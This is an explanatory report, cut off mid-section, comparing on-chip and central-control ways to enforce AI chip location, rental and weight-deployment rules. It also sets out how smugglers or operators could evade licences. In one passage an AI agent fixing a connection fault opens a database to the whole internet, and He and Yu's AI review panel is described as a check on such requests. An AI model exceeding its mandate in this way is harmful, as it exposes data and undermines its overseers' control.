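# Enforcing access and deployment rules on AI compute clusters: on the device or from a central control layer

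## What has to be enforced, and where it can be done

An AI compute cluster is a group of specialised processors, sometimes hundreds of thousands, connected by a fast network so they can work on one task. Companies use clusters to train AI models and to run them for customers. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the cluster and has physical access to it. A *tenant* is a customer that uses someone else's cluster, usually over the internet and often from another country.

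Rules now govern where AI chips may be, who may rent them, how many may work together and which models may run on them. Under *device-side enforcement*, the chip, its *firmware* (the low-level software it loads before anything else runs) or a processor sealed in with it blocks what a rule forbids. Rules can also be enforced from a *central control layer*, meaning the schedulers, identity systems, access services and staff that decide what runs on a cluster and for whom. A third arrangement combines the two, with the chip supplying proof about itself and a central service deciding what to allow. The choice depends on how far a rule-maker can trust the operator, how far it can trust a chip's report about itself, how often the enforcement software breaks, and how many wrongly blocked users the rule-maker would accept to prevent one undetected breach.

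### Three rules and who sets them

The first sample rule allows an owner to use a chip only in an approved country. Governments write this rule and have so far enforced it mostly at the point of export, but chips are moved on afterwards. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, in lots of anywhere from a handful to 10,000.

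The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, aims to track chips after they leave the country. According to the text in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the Commerce Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. Eastland reported in December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, which was not yet law, to the annual defence package.

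The second rule is that a restricted customer may not rent more than a set amount of compute. A US rule of this type took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government writes the rule, but the operator has to carry it out. The same is true of a January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, which allows a licence only if the recipient screens its customers and keeps unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

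The third rule is that a model's weights may run only on approved machines. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model. The developer is most likely to set this rule, to prevent theft. The US government also had an export control on weights in its AI Diffusion Rule, but it never enforced that framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

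Chip makers set rules too. Nvidia sells some chips for data centres and others for gaming. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers have bought gaming chips in bulk and linked them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Operators decide how much of a cluster each tenant gets.

### One job, from the regulator to the circuits

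Suppose a biotechnology company wants 1,000 chips for two weeks in a Malaysian data centre, to run a model it licenses from a developer. All three rules apply to this job, and there are at least seven places where something could stop it.

The first enforcer is the regulator, which can act before a job exists by refusing an export licence for the chips. It can also keep a registry that gives each chip an identifier and tracks it from manufacture to disposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms into four grades of readiness (currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, speculative) and rates a chip registry as near-term. Fewer than two dozen plants made the relevant kinds of chip in 2023, so chips would enter the registry from few places. A regulator has authority over many operators but cannot see the individual jobs they run.

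The next place to enforce rules is the provider's account system. The provider asks who owns and runs the company and what the compute is for, which is the "know your customer" check that banks make. It can refuse the account or suspend it later. Ansari rates this kind of access control as currently deployable, since cloud companies already do it. But a customer refused by one provider can try another, and the check doesn't cover companies that use their own chips.

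Once the company has an account, it submits its job to the scheduler, the software that assigns waiting jobs to machines. Checking a job at this stage, before it can start, is called *admission control*. To enforce the customer rule, the scheduler adds the job's chip-hours (1,000 chips for 14 days is 336,000) to the company's running total and compares the result with the limit. Providers already record chip-hours because they bill by them.

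Network equipment, which connects the servers the scheduler picks, could limit the size of a job by slowing the traffic between chips. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a US government request for comment, would limit a chip's communication with anything outside its authorised group to less than one gigabyte per second. But O'Gara and colleagues explain that a switch receives information only about the devices plugged into it, so it cannot establish the size of the whole cluster by itself. Cluster management software has information about the whole cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it, because an operator might tamper with it cheaply.

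The host server, the ordinary computer that the AI chips plug into, then loads the program and the weights. It could reject a program that is not on an approved list, but the operator administers the host and so can normally change the list or copy the weights. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by running the work in a hardware-protected area that the operator's own software cannot read or alter. The developer in the example could send its weights encrypted, with the key going only to the protected area.

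The last two places are in the chip itself. Its firmware can prevent the chip from starting, or stop it from continuing to run without a valid permit. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlines a security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and any required operating licence was current. One form of permit is the *offline licence*, which lets a chip do a set amount of work before it needs a new licence, like credit on a prepaid phone.

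The circuits sit below the firmware, and nobody can rewrite them after manufacture. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small blocks across the chip each control a piece of essential logic and halt it when their authorisation runs out. Ansari classes the design as requiring R&D.

Further down this list, the information gets poorer and the controls get harder for the operator to remove. An operator can override the account system in an afternoon, though that system holds the tenant's ownership papers. A circuit is very hard to override but has no data on the tenant's parent company. This tradeoff is the main reason people disagree about where to put the check.

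Any single checkpoint also has a weakness. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 publication of the US standards institute NIST, compares it to airport security, which checks passengers once and then trusts everyone in the boarding area. Similarly, if a scheduler admits a job based on its description, the biotechnology company could then start something quite different on the same 1,000 chips. NIST recommends placing checks as close as possible to what they protect, so that the trusted area is small, and repeating them throughout the session.

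### Evidence, decision and action

Stopping a job involves three tasks. Someone or something has to gather evidence about the job, judge that evidence against the rule, and act on the judgement.

NIST calls the second of these the *decision point* and the third the *enforcement point*. At the decision point, a policy engine judges each request against the rule and grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator sends out the resulting commands. The enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, monitoring and cutting off the connection. The policy engine uses evidence that includes identity records, activity logs, threat reports and data on whether the requesting machine has its security patches. NIST adds that these are logical components, so a single machine can perform the work of several components, or several machines can share the work of one.

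Evidence from a chip usually takes the form of an *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software and settings it started with. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how attestation works. In one of its examples, a bank's server might demand an attestation before it deals with another machine. The device sends its attestation to a *verifier*, a service that checks it against known good values and reports the result. A third party, such as the bank's server, reads the report and applies its own policy to decide whether to deal with the device.

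The signature is useful only if the device cannot sign a false statement. That depends on the device's *root of trust*, the hardware and keys on which all its other security claims rest. In Nvidia's H100 chip, this includes keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. Starting from the root, the device builds a chain of measurements. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the next program before that program starts, that program measures the operating system's core, and so on. Nothing inside the device measures the first link, so the verifier has to rely on someone else, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for it.

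The three tasks can be done in different places, as the sample rules show, and the model rule is the clearest example. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that puts an encrypted machine-learning model on devices it sells and keeps the key. To run the model, a device sends an attestation to the manufacturer's service, which releases the key if the result is good. The device supplies the evidence, and the central service makes the decision and acts on it. The chip never has to block anything, because a machine without the key can't read the model.

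For the country rule, O'Gara and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the first, an outside authority works out where the chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The authority then decides what to do. In the second, the chip determines its own location and restricts itself if that location is forbidden, so the device performs all three tasks.

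The Chip Security Act is closer to the first arrangement. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, its main provisions in March 2026 were location verification, a duty on manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, and a study of further safeguards. These provisions require collecting evidence and do not include an off-switch, though people often talk about the bill as if it would put one in every chip.

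The customer rule is the hardest to enforce on a device, because checking it requires ownership records and rental totals across many machines, and perhaps many providers. The chips could still carry out the enforcement. If a central service found that a customer was over its limit, it could decline to renew the licences of the chips concerned, which would then stop working.

Each of the three tasks can be done in either of two places, which gives eight possible combinations for each rule, and more if a task is split between places. The question "on the chip or in the centre?" is therefore too coarse, and much of the argument about it comes from people having different tasks in mind.

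### Outages and errors

Every arrangement needs a rule for what happens when the check is not working. A system that *fails open* allows activity until the check is restored, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. If the timing servers for Malaysia go down overnight, chips that fail closed stop, and the biotechnology company loses a night's work. Chips that fail open keep running, including any that a smuggler has moved to a forbidden country.

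A check can also work as designed and still give the wrong answer. A *false alarm* is a permitted use that the system flags or blocks. An inspector who looks for secret AI training by its heavy, steady power draw may flag a climate simulation, because power readings alone cannot distinguish the two. Ansari found no published study that measures how often this happens. A *missed violation* is a forbidden use that the system neither flags nor blocks. For example, a restricted company could rent just under the limit from each of three providers that don't share records.

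Outages feed into the same two totals. Failing closed stops permitted work, as a false alarm does, and failing open lets violations through.

### The three positions

Device-side enforcement, and enforcement split between the device and a central layer, have been in use for years in settings less hostile than export control. CNAS cites the iPhone, whose on-chip mechanisms prevent users from installing unauthorised applications, so the device both decides and acts. It also cites Google, which uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been tampered with. In that case the device only supplies the proof. Every commercial cloud already exercises central control when it suspends an account. For AI clusters, the three positions divide the tasks roughly as follows.

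| Position | Evidence | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce on the chip | The chip's own meters, location estimate and stored licence | The chip, under rules in its firmware or circuits | The chip slows down or stops |
| Enforce from the central control layer | Ownership papers, billing records, scheduler and network logs | The operator's access service and staff | The account system or scheduler refuses or ends the job |
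| Divide the work | The chip's attestation, plus the central records | A central service that the operator, developer or regulator runs | The service withholds a key, a licence or a place in the queue; in some designs the chip then stops |

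## The case for enforcing rules on the chip

Supporters of device-side enforcement want the rule in the chip because the chip is the one component that stays with the computation, wherever someone ships it and whoever runs it. When a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to China, the scheduler, the account records and the staff who approved the original buyer stay behind.

Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. O'Gara and colleagues point out that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but a chip is a physical object and its holder can keep others from using it. As of 2023, high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so changing them would not affect phones, cars or laptops.

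Aarne, Fist and Withers add an economic argument in their CNAS report. Export controls have to be far-reaching to work, which costs American chip firms sales and alienates partner countries. If chips could block unauthorised users themselves, the US could sell to most buyers in a country and shut out a few. Instead, the US widened its controls in November 2026, imposing licence requirements on chips headed to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, explained in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the main aim was to counter smuggling. The requirements also apply to honest buyers in those countries.

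Other supporters are thinking of international agreements. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, argues that punishing a breach afterwards may be pointless if it has already led to a catastrophe, and concludes that no party should be technically able to break the rule. In *Part II* of a later series on the same idea, Petrie and Aarne (2025) accept that a regulator inside one country could rely on cloud providers to verify how customers use chips. Rival states, though, may have nobody they would both trust to look that deeply into their AI programmes. The case for enforcement on the chip is strongest here, because the central control layer in each state belongs to one of the rivals.

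### Offline licensing

The CNAS team and a group led by Gabriel Kulp at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed offline licensing in general terms. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

The licence is a small file containing an amount of work, the identity number of one chip, and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored in its firmware. Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace everything a chip does. All AI chips can count clock cycles, which track the time a chip is in use more closely than other measures do.

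A chip with this firmware would go through the following steps:

1. It starts through *secure boot*, which means that it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. It also compares the firmware's version number with a stored minimum, so the owner cannot go back to an older version without the licensing code.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence. The signature must match the regulator's key, the chip number must match its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, and the amount of work must be a reasonable figure (not negative, for instance).
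3. If it finds no valid licence, it sends an error message requesting one and runs no computations.
4. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Petrie's sample licence permits 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The biotechnology company's two-week job would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles on each chip, so the operator would need three licences per chip and 3,000 for the whole job. It could load them all beforehand, because a chip can store several. The chips would not need an internet connection. Petrie suggests that the owner of an isolated cluster could email its chip numbers to the regulator.

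In step 2, checking the chip number stops an owner from buying one licence and copying it to thousands of chips, and checking the licence number stops them from using the same licence forever.

The second defence depends on the memory that holds the record of used licences. If the owner can rewrite that memory, they can save a copy before using a licence and restore it afterwards, and the chip will accept the licence again. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature. Petrie prefers a counter made of tiny fuses, which can only go up. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for it. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences of about 18 days each to last five years, and a chip with 20 would need licences of three months. A longer licence lets a smuggled chip run for longer after the regulator stops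 issuing new licences.

The chip could instead produce a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign a licence that includes the number. This needs no record of old licences, but every restart depends on a working licence service.

Petrie lists several other attacks. An owner might hoard licences to outlast a future ban, so the regulator could demand an attestation that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could create licences at will, though requiring signatures from several regulators would make that harder. An owner might also tamper with the wires to the meter. The chip could compare several meters and discard its remaining allowance if they disagreed. Petrie offers less against an attacker who disables the halting mechanism, since the defence depends on how the manufacturer builds it. Petrie argues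 more broadly that physical attacks need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

An attack that exploits a software flaw on one chip may work on all of them. If a manufacturer releases signed firmware with a security flaw, owners who never install a later version can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes secure boot and protection against older firmware, from which Petrie infers that the chip has secure memory. It is unclear how much of that memory is free.

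Chips already in use are a bigger problem for the firmware plan. A factory can load the licensing firmware on every new chip, but the owner of an old chip has to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a legal duty, or a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future chip purchases. These measures would probably work on a large data-centre company, but a smuggler who already has the chips and never expected a warranty would have little reason to install software that might switch them off.

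### What has happened since 2024

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment was possible within a year. Petrie was optimistic partly because Nvidia had already done something more complicated in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. That restriction had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a licence only has to turn the chip on or off. Intel also sells Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor. According to Ansari, the RAND group compared its version of offline licensing to this product. In the RAND version, a chip runs at 1% of its performance after its licence expires, so a two-week job would take almost four years.

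But manufacturers built these features to sell more products, and the customer usually has no strong reason to break them. CNAS warns that commercial security features are generally not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

In Congress, the main advocate of operating licences is Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. Reuters reported on his early plan for a bill to track exported chips and stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would cover only location. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that drew on an interview in MIT Technology Review. The bill, so far only announced, would require licences to operate advanced processors,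 and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

Nvidia has also moved towards tracking. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported at the end of November 2026 that the company would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies their chips' identity and location. Nvidia would also limit exports and check customers' sites after delivery, but none of these measures would stop a chip from running.

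### Limits on cluster size

A licence that switches a chip on or off works the same way for a university with eight chips as for a company with 80,000. Supporters of on-chip rules have therefore looked for a way to let people use small numbers of chips freely while preventing large clusters, which companies need to train the most advanced models.

The RAND group proposes a "fixed set", in which each chip can communicate at full speed only with a group of pre-authorised chips and has a slow connection to everything else. If each set held 64 chips, the biotechnology company's 1,000 chips would form 16 sets. If the model it licenses fits on 64 chips or fewer, the company could run a separate copy on each set and might never notice the restriction. A company trying to train one large model across all 1,000 chips would notice immediately, because training involves constant exchanges between chips.

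An adjustable cap would limit how many chips can work together without specifying in advance which ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips and other network components. Encryption could establish which components are in a cluster and, if a regulation authorised it, limit how many could join. The operator could replace a broken chip without asking anyone to change a list, and a regulator could raise the cap for a trusted company or lower it in an emergency. However, a cap requires a more complicated mechanism, since all the chips have to arrive at the same count of how many there are, and each has to receive reliable counts from the others.

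Both designs assume that large-scale training needs fast connections, and that assumption is weakening. Ansari cites research in which developers spread training over links with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than the most advanced ones, and it is unclear whether the method will work at that scale. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would prevent training of the most advanced models and still permit legitimate scientific computing, so for now a regulator would have to guess where to set it.

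### Hardware designed for enforcement

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most ambitious proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can encrypt results so that only a chosen recipient can read them, sign statements about what the chip has done, and block work that breaks any rule included in its firmware.

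Guarantee processors would support a much wider range of controls than a meter of clock cycles. For example, a set of them could add up the arithmetic operations their chips performed in a training run and certify that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact total or the model's design. They could also require safety tests for any model above a certain size.

The rules would be updatable. For example, the guarantee processor might require new firmware every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. The power to change the rules could be assigned to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments voting together. Requiring several governments to agree is partly meant to stop one of them from using that power to disable another country's chips.

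The enclosure protects against an owner who opens the box. If its sensors detect tampering, they trigger a circuit that wipes the chip's secret keys and can also blow many microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again. The 2024 memo also discusses nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, as a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between two levels of protection. Verifying what a chip has done only requires that tampering leave marks an inspector can find. To guarantee what the chip will do in future, the enclosure has to disable it before the attacker gets through, because marks won't deter an owner who no longer cares about inspectors.

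Petrie and Aarne also compare ways to get this hardware into data centres. The most secure is to build it into the chip or its circuit board, but that requires the manufacturer's cooperation and years of preparation. A third party could instead replace an existing part, such as the card that connects the server to the network, with a flexHEG version. This would be faster to deploy, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added part from the chip. Firmware and ordinary software are faster still, but they rely on whatever security the hardware already has. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a 1–2% increase in data-centre cost would be acceptable in typical cases, and 5% if regulations demanded it.

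Petrie's embedded blocks are thousands of small circuits, each of which would halt part of the chip without a valid licence. This approach is almost the opposite of the enclosure, because an attacker would have no single protection to defeat. According to Ansari, each block contains circuitry to verify a signature, a small random-number generator and a permanently wired public key. It needs fewer than 40,000 transistors.

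Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. They would take up roughly the same share of the chip's area if their transistors were packed as densely as those elsewhere on the chip.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. An attacker can learn secrets by measuring a circuit's power use, or make it skip a check by briefly disturbing its voltage, and makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting against these attacks takes extra circuitry. But even if the extra circuitry tripled the size of every block, the blocks would take up only 1.5% of the chip. The more serious weakness is that the blocks sit all over the chip's surface with no sealed boundary around them, while flexHEG's designers can put all their protection into one enclosure. However, breaking through that enclosure defeats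 the whole system, whereas disabling one block leaves the other 9,999 working.

A manufacturer could also cheaply tie limits to the counters the H100 already has for arithmetic operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them.

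### How long it would take

Ansari's 2026 ratings put most of these mechanisms a long way from use.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Published estimates of time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing by firmware update | No separate rating | Petrie: deployment possible within a year |
| Hardware-enforced licensing, including embedded blocks | Requires R&D | CNAS, for on-chip mechanisms generally: 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years of roll-out |
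| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Petrie and Aarne, for the built-in version: 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier |
| On-chip limits on communication between chips | Speculative | None |

Petrie and Aarne's range is the sum of two estimates. They guess that it would take one to four years to get the changes into all leading chip designs. They then use an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which suggests that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. If manufacturers started in January 2027, older chips would drop out of frontier work between late 2030 and late 2034. The CNAS figures, as Ansari reports them, add up to five and a half to eight years, which would mean mid-2032 to the start of 2035.

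The two estimates are similar, but Aarne helped write both, so they aren't independent. According to the 2024 memo, a concentrated effort could produce convincing flexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still placed flexHEG at an early design stage.

Delay could also make on-chip rules less effective. They are practical now because a few companies in a few allied countries make almost all advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the development work is finished. If China can make enough competitive chips of its own, a rule built into American designs will not affect those chips.

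### Trying it on the three rules

FlexHEG is well suited to enforcing the rule that a model's weights may run only on approved machines. The guarantee processor can encrypt the weights before they leave the chip, so that only specific other flexHEG devices can decrypt them. The approved list is then a list of keys, and a chip can check a key without outside information. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers could even let a model run in a country they don't trust, because people there could use the model but not copy it or remove its safeguards. Offline licensing can't enforce this rule, since a chip uses up clock cycles in the same way whichever model it runs. FlexHEG couldn't help once an unencrypted copy had leaked, because that copy would run on any of the ordinary chips that will be around for years.

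Offline licensing is less effective at enforcing the country rule than it first appears, because a licence, though tied to one chip, is a file that can be emailed anywhere. A shell company in Malaysia could apply for licences, claim that its chips were still in Johor, and forward the files to Shenzhen. Petrie acknowledges that smugglers could try false applications. The regulator could inspect sites at random and stop issuing licences for missing chips, which would stop working when their current licences expired, within days or months depending on the licence length. That would be a big improvement on the present situation, in which a smuggled chip works until it wears out, but it requires inspectors.

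A flexHEG chip could apply the country rule more directly by halting unless it can verify that it is close to a trusted server at a known location. Even then, CNAS expects that governments would need some way to track who owns the chips and inspect them for tampering. A chip cannot apply the country rule without some evidence of where it is, so for this rule the 2024 memo can't be right that on-chip checks would remove the need for registries, location checks and human inspections altogether. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues later widened the flexHEG concept. Ansari notes that they now think fully automatic compliance checking on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

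The customer rule is still the hardest to enforce, because even a chip that meters its own work and limits its connections has no information about who is renting it. If a restricted company rents 1,000 chips in the morning and a hospital rents the same chips in the afternoon, the meter records one total for both. This gap is large in practice. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented outside China supply two-fifths of China's AI compute, and none of those chips has to enter the country.

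Supporters reply that the licensing process can supply the missing information. Petrie says a licence application could include details of the owner, the purpose and the location, and Petrie and Aarne suggest making new licences conditional on evidence from auditors that the owner has followed the rules. A regulator could look up the biotechnology company, check its running total, and issue exactly 3,000 licences for its two-week job.

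This depends on the operator being honest, because Petrie's licence names a chip and an amount of work but not a tenant. An operator could obtain licences for the biotechnology company and rent the chips to someone else, and the chips would run normally. Designers could add the tenant's identity to the licence and make the chip require proof of it, but someone would still have to verify who the tenant is and who owns it. The regulator would also have to approve individual rentals, whereas Petrie designed the system for occasional reporting that would barely inconvenience an approved owner. For each approval, the regulator would have to rely on the operators' own records for ownership papers and rental totals.

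## The case for enforcing rules from a central control layer

Supporters of central control start with those records, which the operator already has and can act on without a chip redesign. Lennart Heim and colleagues made the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud*. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), they think companies that rent out compute can serve as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers, roles a regulator would otherwise have to fill itself.

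Janet Egan and Heim compare cloud computing providers to banks. Governments make banks check their customers because money launderers have trouble moving large sums without a bank. Egan and Heim regard access to cloud computing as a similar bottleneck, and they want the US government to make companies that rent out compute for advanced AI run the same "know your customer" checks.

A central layer also has a list of which chips are working together and for whom, because its scheduler assigns every job. Even if the chips could count one another, they would have no record of who was using them.

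Central rules are also quick to change. A customer's limit is a number in a database, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a dashboard for adjusting such numbers. Speed matters because limits on compute go out of date. According to Ansari, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by roughly a factor of three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. If a limit of 750 chips is just low enough to stop a customer from training a certain model today, it would have to drop to 250 in a year to have the same effect. An operator could make that change in minutes, without waiting for new firmware or new chips.

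But the law often changes more slowly than the technology. The US government took 18 months to replace its AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would not enforce the rule.

The strongest practical argument for central control is that many of the tools already exist. Of 20 ways to govern a model after training, Ansari rates 15 as "currently deployable", based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS had documented by May 2026. This rating means that at least one major company already runs a commercial product that does the basic job, not that a regulator could rely on the product against someone trying to cheat. On the same scale, hardware-enforced licensing and flexHEG still require R&D.

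### From the identity check to revocation

The biotechnology company that wants 1,000 chips in Malaysia would meet the central controls in roughly the following order.

The provider starts with a know-your-customer check, which asks about ownership because a restricted company could otherwise rent through a subsidiary with a harmless name. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, which Ansari cites as a precedent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody has tested whether reporting by cloud companies works against people determined to defeat it.

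Next, the provider gives the account a quota. Egan and Heim propose that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 400,000 chip-hours, with warnings at half and four-fifths of that, the biotechnology company's job, which uses 24,000 chip-hours a day, would trigger warnings on the ninth and fourteenth days. The job would finish under the threshold, at 336,000 chip-hours, but the provider would have more than five days between the first warning and the end of the job to ask what the company planned to do next.

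Admission control comes in when the company submits the job. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across large numbers of machines, and Slurm, a common scheduler in scientific computing, can both refuse a job at this stage. Suppose the rules let a restricted customer use no more than 750 chips at a time, and the biotechnology company has a parent in Shanghai. The policy engine would go through the request like this:

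| Item in the request | Record for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Site: Johor, Malaysia | List of approved sites for these chips | Pass |
| Customer: the biotechnology company | Ownership papers, which name a parent in Shanghai | Restricted, so the 750-chip limit applies |
| Size: 1,000 chips | The limit, minus the customer's current use of zero | Fail, by 250 chips |
| Model: licensed from a developer | The developer's list of approved machines | Pass |

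The scheduler would reject the job before it used any chips. If the parent were in Copenhagen, the limit would not apply and the same job would start. The company could also resubmit the job with 700 chips, and it would be accepted. If the company then requested another 100, the policy engine would add them to the 700 already running and reject the request.

A check like this can only test conditions that someone has written down in advance. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, give the example of an AI agent that has permission to manage firewalls and tries to fix a connection fault by opening a database to the whole internet. The request is valid and the agent has authority to make it, so a policy engine lets it through. Similarly, all four lines of the table would pass if the biotechnology company's papers concealed the parent in Shanghai.

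He and Yu suggest adding a panel of different AI models that review the reasons for a request as well as its form. In their tests on invented cloud-management scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.5% for a single AI reviewer, and typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. But those safety results exclude the ambiguous scenarios, and a restricted company would presumably try to make its requests ambiguous.

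Admission control sets the size of a job at the start. Network controls can prevent the tenant from later combining it with jobs elsewhere. Ansari describes services from Google and AWS that let customers put a boundary around their machines to control where data goes. Customers use them to protect their own data, but an operator could use the same kind of boundary to keep a restricted tenant's 700 chips from joining a larger group in another building.

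While the job runs, the operator records the chip type, the hours, the network layout, and the chips' power and bandwidth use. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues rate this data collection as "highly feasible". The records can expose a job that doesn't match its description. For example, a company running many separate copies of an existing model would normally have much less traffic between chips than one training a new model. Software can look for such mismatches, although it will flag some accurate descriptions and miss some false ones.

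An operator that finds a breach can act at once, for example by having the scheduler cancel a job in progress. Under Anthropic's usage policy, staff slow an account down, then suspend it, then terminate it. A chip with an offline licence, by contrast, would keep working until the licence ran out. But closing an account doesn't recover results that the customer has already downloaded, and it requires a willing operator and running control software.

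### Access tiers on model platforms

Many AI customers pay to send requests to a model instead of renting chips. The model runs on machines that belong to its developer or to a cloud company. This is the simplest way to enforce the rule that a model's weights may run only on approved machines, because the customer never receives the weights. The platform only has to control what each account may do.

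Platforms use tiers to limit how much each customer can use a model. In Ansari's survey, OpenAI had a free tier and five paid ones, which customers reached after paying $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute (a token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word). Its Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. A platform can cut a customer's use of a model almost immediately by moving the account down a tier or changing what a tier allows.

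The companies use these tiers for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity. A customer's tier reveals little about who they are, because a restricted company can pay $1,000 as easily as a hospital can. Platforms have stricter procedures for some models. Google, for example, requires customers to accept separate terms before they use some advanced models on its platform, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

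Deployment permissions can also cover location. AWS controls access to models by region, and Anthropic lets customers choose between processing in the US and processing anywhere. These settings could help a platform apply a country rule to its own data centres. However, they record where the platform receives and routes a request, which does not prove where the chip that processed it is located.

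The records also have limits. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content left out. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for some advanced models. An investigator who began four months after a suspected breach would have to rely on any other records the platform had kept, such as bills.

Customers are also harder to identify on a model platform than in a data centre. A company that rents 1,000 chips is easy to identify and commits to a long job. A model platform receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs, and an account holder may be passing on requests from its own customers. Monitoring each request intrudes on users' privacy far more than adding up chip-hours does.

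Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against one with moderate resources, and only 3 against an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal network. These ratings are for users who attack the platform from outside, and a dishonest operator is harder to defend against.

### The US rule on remote access

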